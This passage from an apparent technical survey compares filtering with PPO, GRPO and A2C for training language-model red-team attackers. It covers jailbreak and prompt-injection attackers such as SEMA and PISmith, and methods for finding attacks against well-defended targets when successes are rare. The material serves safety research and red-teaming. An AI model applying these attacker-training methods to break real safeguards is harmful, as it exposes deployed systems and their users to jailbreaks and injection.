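In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(s(x)/β) as the evidence. They stress that without the penalty, the optimal attacker would send only its highest-scoring texts, even with better exploration or a perfect reward. With the penalty, two prompts with equal success rates keep the relative frequencies they had in the starting model. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*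 uses a GFlowNet objective that directly targets a reward-tilted distribution of this kind.

In the two-type example, strong prompts succeed 30 percent of the time and weak ones 1 percent. With β = 0.1, the strong prompts get a weight of 0.1 × e^3 = 2.01 and the weak ones get 0.9 × e^0.1 = 0.99, so the strong prompts' share is 2.01/3.00, or about 67 percent.

| β | Share of strong prompts | Success rate |
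|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 66.9% | 20.4% |
| 0.05 | 97.3% | 29.2% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 30.0% |

With a β of 1, training barely changes this attacker, while a β of 0.01 hardly restrains it. Tava uses 0.005. The useful range depends on how much success rates differ between prompts, so a β that suits one target may be far too high or too low for another.

Training may not reach the optimum. If we again include the prompt that always succeeds but that the attacker writes once in a million attempts, it would make up 92 percent of the optimal attacker's output at β = 0.05. But a policy-gradient run that never samples this prompt, or anything like it, gets no signal that it exists.

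Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves a related guarantee for GRPO. With 0-or-1 scores and a KL penalty, repeated exact GRPO updates bring the success rate to a fixed level that depends on β and the starting rate, and is always above the starting rate.

### Repeated filtering as penalised optimisation

Each exact round of filtering multiplies a prompt's probability by s(x), up to rescaling, so k rounds give Brun and Sun's distribution, which is proportional to p0(x)s(x)^k. Since s(x)^k equals exp(k log s(x)), this is

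p0(x) exp( log s(x) / β ), with β = 1/k.

Repeated filtering gives the KL-penalised optimum with log s(x), rather than s(x), as the reward. Each extra round has the same effect as a weaker penalty. After n rounds, the equivalent penalty is β = 1/n, so ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1.

Filtering is a form of reinforcement learning. It belongs to an older family of methods analysed in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021). Brun and Sun note that the updates are the same.

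The logarithm makes a real difference to which attacks gain. Filtering responds to ratios between success rates, and KL-penalised training responds to differences:

| Success rates of two prompts | Advantage to the better prompt from one filtering round | Advantage from KL-penalised training at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 1% | 100 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% and 90% | 1.8 times | 55 times |

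Filtering is good at separating attacks that occasionally work from attacks that almost never do, but slow to separate good attacks from very good ones, as in Russo's example of two options with nearly equal success rates. KL-penalised training is better at the second task and worse at the first. With only two types of prompt, some β always gives the same mix as k rounds of filtering (β = 0.085 matches one round in the example), but with three or more types, generally no β does.

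Russo proves that one exact filtering round gives the largest first-order improvement possible within a limited chi-squared distance of the starting attacker. This distance is the average of (new probability/old probability − 1)² over the starting attacker's prompts. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, limits KL distance instead. If an update raised the one-in-a-million prompt to 10 percent of the output, the chi-squared distance would be about 10,000, while the KL distance that TRPO limits would be about 0.1. Developers choose TRPO's limit, whereas the data determine the limit in filtering, which is about 5 in the two-type example. One round of filtering is therefore much less likely than a TRPO update to make a rare attack common.

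### Where the equivalence fails

The derivation assumes unlimited samples and perfect fitting. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss from using a limited pool. If the pool covers a share c of the optimal distribution, the best attacker confined to that pool falls β log(1/c) short of the optimum. At β = 0.1, a pool that covers 10 percent loses 0.23 on the penalised objective. More passes through the same data cannot recover this loss, but fresh samples from the updated attacker can. Policy-gradient methods collect those samples far more often.

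Shu and colleagues also show how fine-tuning can aim for the KL-penalised optimum. The developers sample from the starting model and weight every output by exp(r/β), rather than discarding failures. The result assumes that each output has one fixed score, as the answer to a mathematics problem does. Attack prompts don't, because the target may refuse on one try and comply on the next. At β = 0.1, a success gets about 22,000 times the weight of a failure, so weighting by single trials is almost the same as filtering. In the two-type example, it gives a strong share of 76.8 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for one filtering round and 66.9 percent for the KL-penalised optimum. To reach that optimum by weighting, the developers would have to try each prompt many times to estimate s(x).

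The two methods behave differently when the attacker cannot fit its target distribution exactly. Fine-tuning minimises the loss on successful attacks, and leaving out any kind of success raises that loss sharply, so an attacker that cannot fit them all tends to spread its probability across them. The penalised policy gradient measures error on the attacker's own output, so an attacker can do well while ignoring most kinds of successful attack. This is one of several reasons why attacks may lose variety.

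The methods also differ in how they use failed attacks. Policy-gradient training with a baseline lowers the probability of attacks that score below the baseline. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient on fresh samples, but it can affect training in practice because batches are small and PPO and GRPO reuse them. Lowering the probability of particular failures also lowers the probability of similar texts, some of which might have worked. Rejection sampling discards failures, so it avoids this side effect but doesn't directly discourage an attack that keeps failing.

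Real runs also stop long before the optimum. With 24 updates and a β of 0.005, the final state of Tava's attacker depends far more on the learning rate and the number of updates than on the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly observes that in language-model training generally, explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance.

The simple power s(x)^k applies to single-prompt attacks. In a conversation, a message's chance of leading to success depends on how the attacker continues, which changes from round to round. Brun and Sun's general formula therefore multiplies a different success probability for each round. They still prove convergence, but their guarantee on its speed is much weaker.

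### What stabilises PPO attackers

There is little theory to guide the choice of settings such as batch size, and small implementation details can determine whether a PPO run works. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared five attacker-training methods on one shared PPO implementation so that such details would not distort the results. The attacker was GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In one task, the attacker added up to ten tokens to the opening words of a film review, and the target, also GPT-2, continued the text. In the other, the attacker wrote instructions for a version of GPT-2 trained to follow them. Hate-speech classifiers scored the target's output. The researchers ran each configuration with three random seeds, using 50,000 target queries per run.

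Training was more stable with large batches. Collecting 256 attacks at a time and computing each gradient step on 16 of them worked better than using batches of 64 or 32 in most experiments. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a more representative sample of the attacker's behaviour. With their default of four passes over each batch, batches of 256 and 64 both give 12,500 gradient steps. The attacker received fresh data four times as often with batches of 64 but still did worse. It therefore seems worth collecting data less often to get a broader sample, at least at this scale.

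They also call both the KL penalty and LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones) necessary. Their results support only part of this claim. For the method they discuss in most detail, removing the KL penalty while keeping LoRA left the score about the same, and removing both made it much worse. This shows that LoRA helps when there is no KL penalty, but not that an attacker trained with LoRA also needs the penalty. LoRA may restrain the attacker enough by itself, and the penalty's weight was only 0.001.

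Several of the methods cap the average score from a gibberish detector, raising the weight on this constraint when the attacker breaks it and lowering the weight otherwise. Under the usual update rule, the weight could swing sharply if its learning rate was wrong. A third finding is that a rule based only on whether the attacker currently meets the cap, not by how much, kept the weight steadier and led to less gibberish.

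GPT-2 is a weak attacker, and neither target had the safety training of a modern chat model. The batch-size result matches what researchers have seen with PPO in other fields, so it is the most likely to generalize. The other results need testing on larger models.

### Variants used for attackers

Most recent attackers use some form of GRPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues list SEMA, which plans whole conversations in advance, and the prompt-injection attackers RL-Hammer and AutoInject. AdvGame, which trains attacker and target together, switched from GRPO to DPO after GRPO proved unstable in that setting. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and target, uses a REINFORCE variant.

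Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained with GRPO in the same kind of setting, but modified the advantage. Their attacker receives separate scores for the harm in the target's answer and the quality of the attacker's prompt. They normalise each score within the group, add the results with chosen weights, and normalise the total across the batch. Adding the raw scores first would give little influence to the score that varies less within a group.

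The variants differ most in their use of the KL penalty. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common in reinforcement learning generally, as developers have moved from learned reward models to checkable rewards. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) dropped it for efficiency. They trained ten sets of LoRA weights on Mistral-7B, one for each style of attack, using a group size of eight. Their reward came from a safety classifier that scored only the attacker's prompt, so training did not require querying the target. The attackers learned to write requests that look unsafe, and the system tested which style worked on a given target only when it was used against that target.

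*PISmith* (2026), which attacks defences against prompt injection, makes a more principled case against the KL penalty. The penalty has two parts. One rewards the attacker for varied output, and the other keeps it close to the starting model. Staying close is useful in ordinary safety training, where the starting model behaves well. An attacker starts from a general-purpose model that has little skill at attacking, so staying close hinders its training. *PISmith* keeps only the first part, as a bonus for randomness.

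The argument is correct but omits the role of the starting model. With only a randomness bonus, the exact optimum gives every possible string of tokens x a probability proportional to exp(s(x)/β), and nearly all of those strings are gibberish. In practice, the text stays readable because training starts from a fluent model and ends early. A small KL penalty or a separate check for gibberish is a more dependable safeguard.

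*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) keeps the penalty and drops PPO's ratio instead. Its attacker starts from a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b whose safety training others had removed. The attacker writes a batch of attacks, and the trainer makes a single pass over them using group-relative advantages.

| Attacker | Advantage | Clipped ratio | KL penalty |
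|---|---|---|---|
| Ziakas and colleagues | Score minus group mean | Yes | No |
| *PISmith* | GRPO | Yes | No, randomness bonus instead |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Each score normalised separately | Yes | Yes |
| Tava | Score minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | Yes | Yes, weight 0.005 |
| *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* | Relative to attacks on the same goal | No | Yes |

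The last of these is close to a round of rejection sampling fine-tuning. Both collect a fixed batch, score it, then train on it, and both can run generation and training on separate hardware. They differ only in that the policy-gradient version also trains on the failures, with negative weights, and makes a single pass over the batch before sampling again.

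## Attack success in direct comparisons

Filtering and policy gradients are closely related in theory, but it takes experiments to show how much their results differ. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used both on the same attacker, although one method started from the model the other had trained.

### Filtering and A2C in the DeepMind study

The attacker and the target were both Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters. A hand-written prompt made the target act as a chatbot. The attacker wrote questions to open a conversation, and a classifier judged whether the target's replies were offensive. The classifier was a smaller Gopher model fine-tuned on conversations labeled for offensiveness.

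The attacker first wrote 500,000 different questions from a one-line instruction, without examples or training (zero-shot prompting). The target replied offensively to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 percent. For few-shot prompting, the researchers then put five of the questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. For supervised learning, they did one round of rejection sampling fine-tuning, training the attacker for one epoch on 90 percent of the 18,444 successful questions. This takes about 260 gradient steps at their batch size of 64.

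The reinforcement-learning runs started from the supervised model and used A2C. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. An output without a question mark received a reward of −3. The loss weighted a KL penalty by α and the A2C term by 1 − α, and the researchers tried three values of α. They then tested 2,598 questions from each attacker, the same number as in a public set of questions written by paid human red-teamers.

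| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher is more repetitive) | Questions that were offensive themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| A2C, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| A2C, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| A2C, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Paid humans | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

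With samples of this size, the standard error of each success rate is at most one percentage point, so the supervised attacker's lead over few-shot prompting could be due to chance. The mildest A2C run's lead over the supervised attacker is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the standard error does not account for variation between training runs.

That mildest run is the study's best evidence for reinforcement learning. It succeeded 1.6 times as often as the supervised attacker, and its questions were almost as varied. Self-BLEU rose by only two points, and the share of three-word sequences that were unique fell from 61.6 to 60.5 percent.

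The stronger runs succeeded far more often but lost most of their variety. In the strongest, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if invisible often drew an offensive reply. A small change in settings caused this shift. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the weight of the KL penalty relative to the A2C term by about a third. Offensive questions explain at most part of the gain. Even if every one in the strongest run had drawn an offensive reply, more than half of the offensive replies would still have come from inoffensive questions.

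An untrained attacker also did surprisingly well. Perez and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Gopher model few-shot examples, chosen almost entirely from those with the highest offensiveness scores, and it succeeded 13.4 percent of the time with a Self-BLEU of 33.7. This matched the success rate of the mildest A2C run with a much smaller model and more varied questions, though 36 percent of the questions were themselves offensive.

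### Why the study does not settle the question

The A2C runs started from the filtered model, so the study compares filtering with filtering plus A2C. The A2C runs also used more target queries, in addition to the 500,000 that produced the training set for filtering. More training on more data should improve an attacker, whichever algorithm is used.

The study used only one round of filtering, so it does not show how much a second or third round would have raised the success rate. If the supervised attacker had written a second pool of 500,000 questions at its 8.7 percent success rate, about 43,500 would have succeeded, more than twice as many as in the first pool.

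The fine-tuning also used a low learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate for A2C. The researchers tried five learning rates and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out successful questions; a higher rate did worse. But that loss measures how well the attacker imitates successful questions, so the rate that minimizes it may not produce the most effective attacker.

The two methods also used different scores for training. Filtering counted every reply with a probability of being offensive above 0.5 as an equal success. The A2C reward was 0.69 for a reply at 0.5 and 4.6 for a reply at 0.99, so A2C training could favor questions that drew blatantly offensive replies.

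Retesting the successful attacks can remove lucky ones from the training set and show how much of the possible gain from a round of filtering was missed. The share that succeeds again estimates the success rate the attacker would reach if fine-tuning reproduced the distribution of successful attacks exactly. If 30 percent of the 18,444 questions had worked again, a rate of only 8.7 percent after fine-tuning would have meant that the fine-tuning fell short. If about 9 percent had worked again, fine-tuning would have done all it could with that pool, and any further gain would have required new samples.

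### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison that isolates the training algorithm has to meet several conditions:

- Both attackers start from the same weights. If one gets a warm-up, so does the other.
- The filtering arm trains on attacks that its own attacker wrote and that worked on the target in question, and it can sample again after each round.
- Both arms get the same number of target queries, including those for attacks that filtering later discards.
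- The researchers put similar effort into choosing the settings of each arm.
- Both attackers face the same new goals with the same number of attempts, and a judge that neither trained against scores them. The researchers repeat each run and report variety next to success.

Comparing attackers at a single budget can mislead, even when the budget is the same for all of them. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, compares its own attack with the reinforcement-learning attackers RL-Hammer and PISmith, first at a common budget and then with the training schedules from their original papers. PISmith's schedule is 44,800 attacks (280 combinations of task and injection, 16 attempts each, ten epochs). Both attackers did better on nearly every defence with their own schedules, and PISmith did much better. A method that learns slowly but keeps improving will lose at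 a small budget and may win at a large one, so researchers should plot success against the number of target queries instead of reporting it at a single budget.

### Supervised baselines that are not filtering

Many papers on attacker models include a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline, but this often means training on existing prompts. In *Active Attacks* (2025), for example, the SFT attacker learns from harmful prompts in two public datasets. Those prompts were not selected for success against the target. Rejection sampling gets its gain from that selection, so a weak result for this baseline is little evidence of how rejection sampling would perform. The baseline could even beat rejection sampling if the public prompts contained good ideas that the attacker would never have sampled.

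*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several other attackers that learned from outside material. PAP and MRJ trained on synthetic data built around fixed strategies, and Jailbreak-R1 imitated known strategies before its reinforcement learning. AmpleGCG trained on successful attacks found by a separate search algorithm. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, the fine-tuning stage uses high-scoring attacks from an attacker already trained with a GFlowNet objective, so the results reflect both stages.

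Other studies tested only one of the two methods. Padmakumar and colleagues compared their GRPO attacker with the untrained Qwen3-8B. On goals outside the training set, the best attacker averaged 37.8 percent success, compared with 20.9 percent for the untrained model. Training helped, but filtering might have helped as much. Zheng and colleagues also had no filtering arm, while HARM had no reinforcement-learning arm.

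The term "best-of-N" can cause similar confusion because it may refer to a search at test time with no training. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker the same number of target queries to use in either of two ways. It made N independent attempts, or it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. The sequential approach succeeded more often, especially with many queries. This suggests that sequential attempts are a better way to fill a pool for filtering than independent sampling, though it doesn't show how to train an attacker.

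### Filtering and GRPO in SEMA

Feng and colleagues included a true filtering arm. Their attacker wrote a whole conversation of up to seven messages before seeing any of the target's replies. The attacker and the training target were both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the training goals were 416 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark.

Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so SEMA starts with a warm-up. It forces the start of each output so that the attacker continues with a list of messages instead of a refusal, then fine-tunes the attacker on ten of these outputs per goal, without any selection. SEMA then trains the attacker with GRPO, using groups of 28 conversations per goal, three passes over the goals and no KL penalty. GPT-4.1-mini scores the target's last answer on how well it matches the original goal, how harmful it is and how detailed it is.

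In the filtering arm, the attacker wrote a group of conversations for each goal, and the researchers ran and scored them, then trained the attacker on the successful ones. They repeated this three times to match GRPO's three passes. A third arm used the same procedure but trained with DPO on pairs of successes and failures. The table gives success rates for one attempt per goal, averaged over three targets: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini.

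| Training | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, three rounds | 31.0% | 24.6% |
| DPO, three rounds | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| GRPO, three passes | 80.1% | 75.0% |

GRPO leads by about 50 points on both benchmarks. The AdvBench test includes the training goals, but HarmBench is a separate set. Success was measured by different classifiers from the model that gave the training scores, so GRPO's lead is unlikely to come only from overfitting to that model's scores.

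The design still leaves several differences between the arms. Feng and colleagues matched the number of passes but do not say whether the arms used equal numbers of target queries. GRPO ran about 35,000 conversations, and filtering ran as many only if it also used groups of 28. They say the filtering arm used the same base model, but not whether it also had the warm-up. The warm-up could matter a great deal, because a smaller Llama model they trained with GRPO but no warm-up kept refusing and learned nothing. GRPO also learned from graded scores, while filtering sorted conversations into successes and failures.

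Learning from failures alone is unlikely to explain GRPO's lead, because DPO also used the failures and did no better than filtering overall, losing on AdvBench and winning slightly on HarmBench. GRPO also sampled new attacks throughout each pass, whereas the other two arms sampled only three times in total.

Feng and colleagues' transfer figures suggest that the attacker trained by filtering had room to improve. On AdvBench, its conversations succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 23.8 percent of the time, but the rate was 44.5 percent among those that had already worked on Qwen2.5-3B. The same selection raised the GRPO attacker's rate only from 77.2 to 85.1 percent. Part of the filtering-trained attacker's gain comes from keeping the easier goals, but if the rest reflects better conversations, another round of selection should have helped it considerably.

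Another result in the same paper suggests that filtering can do much better than 25 to 31 percent. ADV-LLM alternates between sampling adversarial suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) and updating the attacker with what it found. Feng and colleagues treat their own filtering arm as the equivalent of ADV-LLM for conversations. On HarmBench, ADV-LLM succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for the GRPO attacker. However, ADV-LLM had trained on HarmBench goals against a closely related Llama model. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded only 29.6 percent of the time, compared with 79.8 percent for the GRPO attacker.

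SEMA is good evidence that GRPO beats a few rounds of filtering when the starting model is reluctant to attack. The size of GRPO's advantage is much less certain, because nobody has shown what filtering would achieve with the same warm-up, the same number of queries and more frequent sampling.

### Comparisons from mathematical reasoning

Researchers have compared the same algorithms more carefully on mathematics problems, where a program can check each answer. Filtering has other names in that research, including expert iteration and RAFT.

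In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Havrilla, Du and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on two sets of school word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. For expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions per problem, removed the wrong and duplicate ones, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. *Echo Chamber* (2025) compared expert iteration with PPO on much smaller models, with 150 million parameters.

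Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) came closest to a fair comparison in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They gave both RAFT and GRPO 1,024 problems per iteration, sampled four answers to each, and tuned every method's settings. Like GRPO, RAFT resampled from the current model at each iteration. The researchers also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping but still trains only on correct answers.

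| Experiment | Rounds of filtering | Accuracy with filtering | Accuracy with policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, GSM8K, 7B, after supervised training | 2 | 48% | PPO 44% |
| Havrilla and colleagues, GSM8K, 7B, no supervised training | 5 | 31% | PPO 32% |
| Havrilla and colleagues, SVAMP, 7B, no supervised training | 5 | 58% | PPO 44% |
| *Echo Chamber*, GSM8K, 150M | 3 | Below 45% | PPO 60% |
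| Xiong and colleagues, three benchmarks, Qwen 7B | Over 100 | RAFT 52.3%, RAFT++ 56.1% | PPO 52.5%, GRPO 56.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues, three benchmarks, Llama 3B | Over 100 | RAFT 25.9%, RAFT++ 27.6% | PPO 26.9%, GRPO 28.4% |

No algorithm is best in every comparison, and most of the differences are much smaller than in SEMA. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models and higher than PPO. Most of the gap between rejection sampling and policy-gradient methods disappears when both resample equally often.

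Sample counts affect the comparison in the other two studies. In the first row of the table, Havrilla and colleagues' expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO, which needed around 60,000. In the runs without supervised training, they also tried 4 samples per problem instead of 96. Expert iteration then needed about as many samples as PPO on GSM8K but ended a few points lower than it had with 96, which would put it slightly behind PPO. *Echo Chamber* matched the number of examples that each model trained on. That count excludes the wrong answers that expert iteration discarded, and an attacker would have had to query the target for those too.

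Havrilla and colleagues found that restarting from the original model in each round was crucial for the best performance, whereas *Echo Chamber* suggests that the restarts may be why expert iteration changed its model's behavior so slowly. Developers of attacker models should probably try training both with and without restarts.

Which method performs better can also change during training. RAFT++, the filtering method, learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 iterations and then fell behind, so a comparison that stopped at iteration 80 could have favored it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to entropy, a measure of how random the model's output is. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, which left it with fewer new solutions to learn from. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy stayed higher and late progress improved.

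They also examined what GRPO gains from wrong answers. Plain REINFORCE, which scored correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, did worse than RAFT++ on both models. It improved most when the researchers removed problems on which every answer was wrong. GRPO already ignores such problems, and dividing by the standard deviation, as it does, added little. Wrong answers seem to be useful mainly when they can be compared with a correct answer to the same problem.

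### How much carries over to attackers

A low starting success rate does not necessarily rule out filtering. Before training, Havrilla and colleagues' models solved 3 to 6 percent of the problems on the first try, about as often as Gopher's zero-shot questions worked. At that stage, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 22 percent of the GSM8K test problems at least once in 96 tries. After expert iteration, it solved 31 percent on a single try. Some of this improvement probably came from learning the expected format, but it means that training on solved problems helped the model solve others. An attacker could similarly learn from easy goals how to attack harder ones, if the same tactics work on both.

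Other features of mathematics favour filtering. A correct solution is correct every time, whereas a weak attack can pass the filter by luck. The checker for a mathematics problem is reliable, unlike a harm judge. Havrilla and colleagues limit their conclusion in a similar way, noting that PPO tends to do better in highly random environments and that earlier studies found it outperformed expert iteration when the reward came from an imperfect model of human preferences. They suggest that clipping and the KL penalty keep PPO from exploiting such a reward too far, but they did not test this.

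The starting model may matter most. Language models have seen a lot of mathematics before this training begins, and Havrilla and colleagues conclude that neither algorithm explored much beyond what the model could already do. If a model can already produce good solutions, selecting them is nearly enough. A safety-trained model that refuses to write attacks has to change more, and frequent resampling lets it build on each small change. For such a model, SEMA's result is probably a better guide than the near-ties in mathematics. For an attacker that already writes working attacks on most goals, the gap between the algorithms is likely to be smaller, and filtering with frequent resampling is worth trying first.

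## When successful attacks are rare

A well-defended target may resist almost everything a new attacker writes. Neither training method can do much until an attack succeeds. Both find that first success by sampling, but they use it differently.

### Waiting for a success

If a share p of the attacker's prompts succeeds, the first success takes 1/p target queries on average. In the early updates of Tava's co-training runs, p was about 4.2 percent, so the average wait was about 24 queries. At 0.1 percent, it would be 1,000. The actual wait varies widely. There is a 37 percent chance of no success in the first 1/p queries, and it takes about 3/p queries to have a 95 percent chance of at least one.

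Filtering stores successful attacks, so developers can train on them for many epochs and keep them for later rounds. An on-policy method, which learns only from attacks that the current attacker has just written, normally uses each success for one update and then discards it. Some successes are never used at all. Tava capped each update at 512 attacks and made a single pass over them. Across three runs, the attacker trained on only 36,656 of the 82,240 attacks that carried a training signal.

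Discarding a success is expensive if the next one is far away. Suppose each success multiplies the attacker's success rate by m. The waits then add up to at most

(1/p)(1 + 1/m + 1/m² + …) = (1/p) · m/(m − 1).

At p = 0.001, this comes to 2,000 queries if each success doubles the rate, but 11,000 if each success raises it by only 10 percent. Training on a stored success for several epochs can increase m, but the attacker may memorise that one text, which may have worked only by luck. Testing the stored attack ten more times takes far fewer queries than the 1,000 needed to find another success.

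### How often a group carries a signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all attacks get the same score. If each of G attacks succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The chance that the group carries a signal is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
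| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 4.2% | 29.1% | 49.7% | 93.6% |
| 40% | 98.3% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

A larger group is more likely to provide a training signal, but it also requires more attacks. When the success rate p is very small, a group of G attacks provides a signal with probability roughly Gp, so getting one informative group takes about 1/p attacks on average, whatever the group size.

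With groups of 16 and the early success rate of 4.2 percent, the formula predicts a signal in about 50 percent of groups, but Tava measured 39 percent. By the last three updates, the success rate had reached 40.1 percent and 89 percent of groups had a signal, although the formula predicts one in almost every group.

The early gap probably arose because successes were concentrated in some of the goals. As with ASR@k, the formula overstates the signal share when success rates differ between goals. For example, if 53 percent of the goals had a success rate of 7.9 percent and the rest had zero, the average would be 4.2 percent and the signal share 39 percent. This is only one distribution that would fit, and others would too. Differences between goals probably explain the late gap as well, because about one group in ten still had 16 identical outcomes, which would be extremely unlikely if every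 goal had a success rate near 40 percent.

Early training also depended heavily on groups with exactly one success. Tava found that these groups supplied 45 to 66 percent of the positive advantage over the first three updates, depending on the run, and 2 to 8 percent over the last three.

At p = 0.001, a batch of 96 groups would contain only 1.5 informative groups on average, and 22 percent of batches would contain no successes. Tava's trainer skips an update if fewer than 64 attacks, or four groups, carry a signal, and it stops the run after six skips in a row. Neither rule took effect in his runs, but at this success rate only about 7 percent of batches would lead to an update, and about two in three runs would stop after their first six batches.

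### Making more of rare successes

*PISmith* reports that an attacker trained with plain GRPO against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, overfitted to the few attacks that happened to work. Its output became repetitive, and it stopped exploring before it found an attack that worked broadly.

The method makes two changes. Its bonus for randomness is larger when successes are rare, and it switches off once the output is random enough, because an unlimited bonus would push the attacker towards incoherent text. The method also multiplies the advantages of successful attacks, by up to about five, when few attacks succeed. Averaged over 13 test sets, the success rates for a single attempt were:

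- 5 percent with plain GRPO
- 9 percent with the larger advantages alone
- 57 percent with the randomness bonus alone
- 87 percent with both

Exploration clearly mattered most. Increasing the advantages of successful attacks brought a further gain, which *PISmith* explains as stopping failures from outweighing the rare successes. But the positive and negative advantages within a GRPO group already sum to zero. For a single goal, multiplying the positive ones makes the average update larger without changing its direction. The gain may therefore come from a stronger push towards success relative to the randomness bonus. A run with a smaller bonus or a higher learning rate could test this. With small samples, the multiplier also increases the effect of lucky successes.

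Filtering has no need for the multiplier, since it trains only on successes. For exploration, it can sample at a higher temperature.

If every attack fails, neither change gives the attacker a success to reinforce, though the randomness bonus can still change the attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the same algorithm to train a 4-billion-parameter attacker directly against each of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker's success rate was still zero against both. Rewarding novelty does not guarantee a success either, since a PPO attacker trained with such a reward found none against Llama 2.

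### Graded scores

A graded score lets the trainer rank failed attacks. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' system, GPT-4.1 judges the target's answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, harm and detail. It multiplies criteria together, so a refusal scores close to zero. The score therefore helps once the target partly complies, but does little to show which of two refused attacks was better.

GRPO can also turn tiny score differences into large advantages, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group. If 15 refused attacks score 0 and one scores 0.02, that one gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it had been the only real success in the group. This is useful if the 0.02 reflects a small step towards compliance, but if it is noise from the judge, the attacker learns from that noise. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so small score differences produce small advantages.

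Bullwinkel and colleagues use a prompt score that rates whether the attacker's text is coherent, keeps to the goal and follows the assigned strategy, so it gives feedback even when the target refuses everything. It can also reward prompts that look right to the judge but don't work. In long conversations, for example, the attacker itself began answering the harmful request, so the researchers set the score to zero when the text showed signs of this.

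*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) ranks failed attacks by comparing them. A second language model receives the new attack and the best one so far, reasons about which is more likely to succeed, and outputs the probability that it is the new one. That probability is added to the reward, with a weight that changes during training so that it does not outweigh real successes once they appear.

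The comparing model is given the two attacks, the goal and the context, but not the target's answers, so its score is only a prediction of what will work. If its predictions are wrong for the target in question, the attacker can improve its score for the whole query budget without getting closer to success. Chen and colleagues report higher success rates than fixed templates on all four models in their main comparison, but their attacker could query the target up to 260 times per case, so the comparison does not show how much the extra signal contributed.

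Filtering can use graded scores by keeping the highest-scoring attack on each goal, even if it failed. The attacker then learns to imitate some failed attacks, so even near zero, a higher score has to mean that an attack came closer to succeeding.

### Credit for well-formed attempts

An attacker can also fail because its output contains no usable attack. Padmakumar and colleagues got their best results by scoring malformed output (−0.2) slightly below a well-formed failure (0). Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, found that a similar approach worked poorly for prompt injection. With a separate reward for correct formatting, even one with a small weight, the attacker quickly learned the format and neglected the attack.

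The difference does not come from using a penalty in one case and a bonus in the other. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so scores of −0.2, 0 and 1 have exactly the same effect as 0, 0.2 and 1.2. How often attacks succeed is a more likely explanation. Consider two groups of 16, each with one malformed output:

| Rest of the group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a well-formed failure | Advantage of the malformed output |
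|---|---|---|---|
| 15 well-formed failures | – | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 1 success, 14 well-formed failures | +3.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

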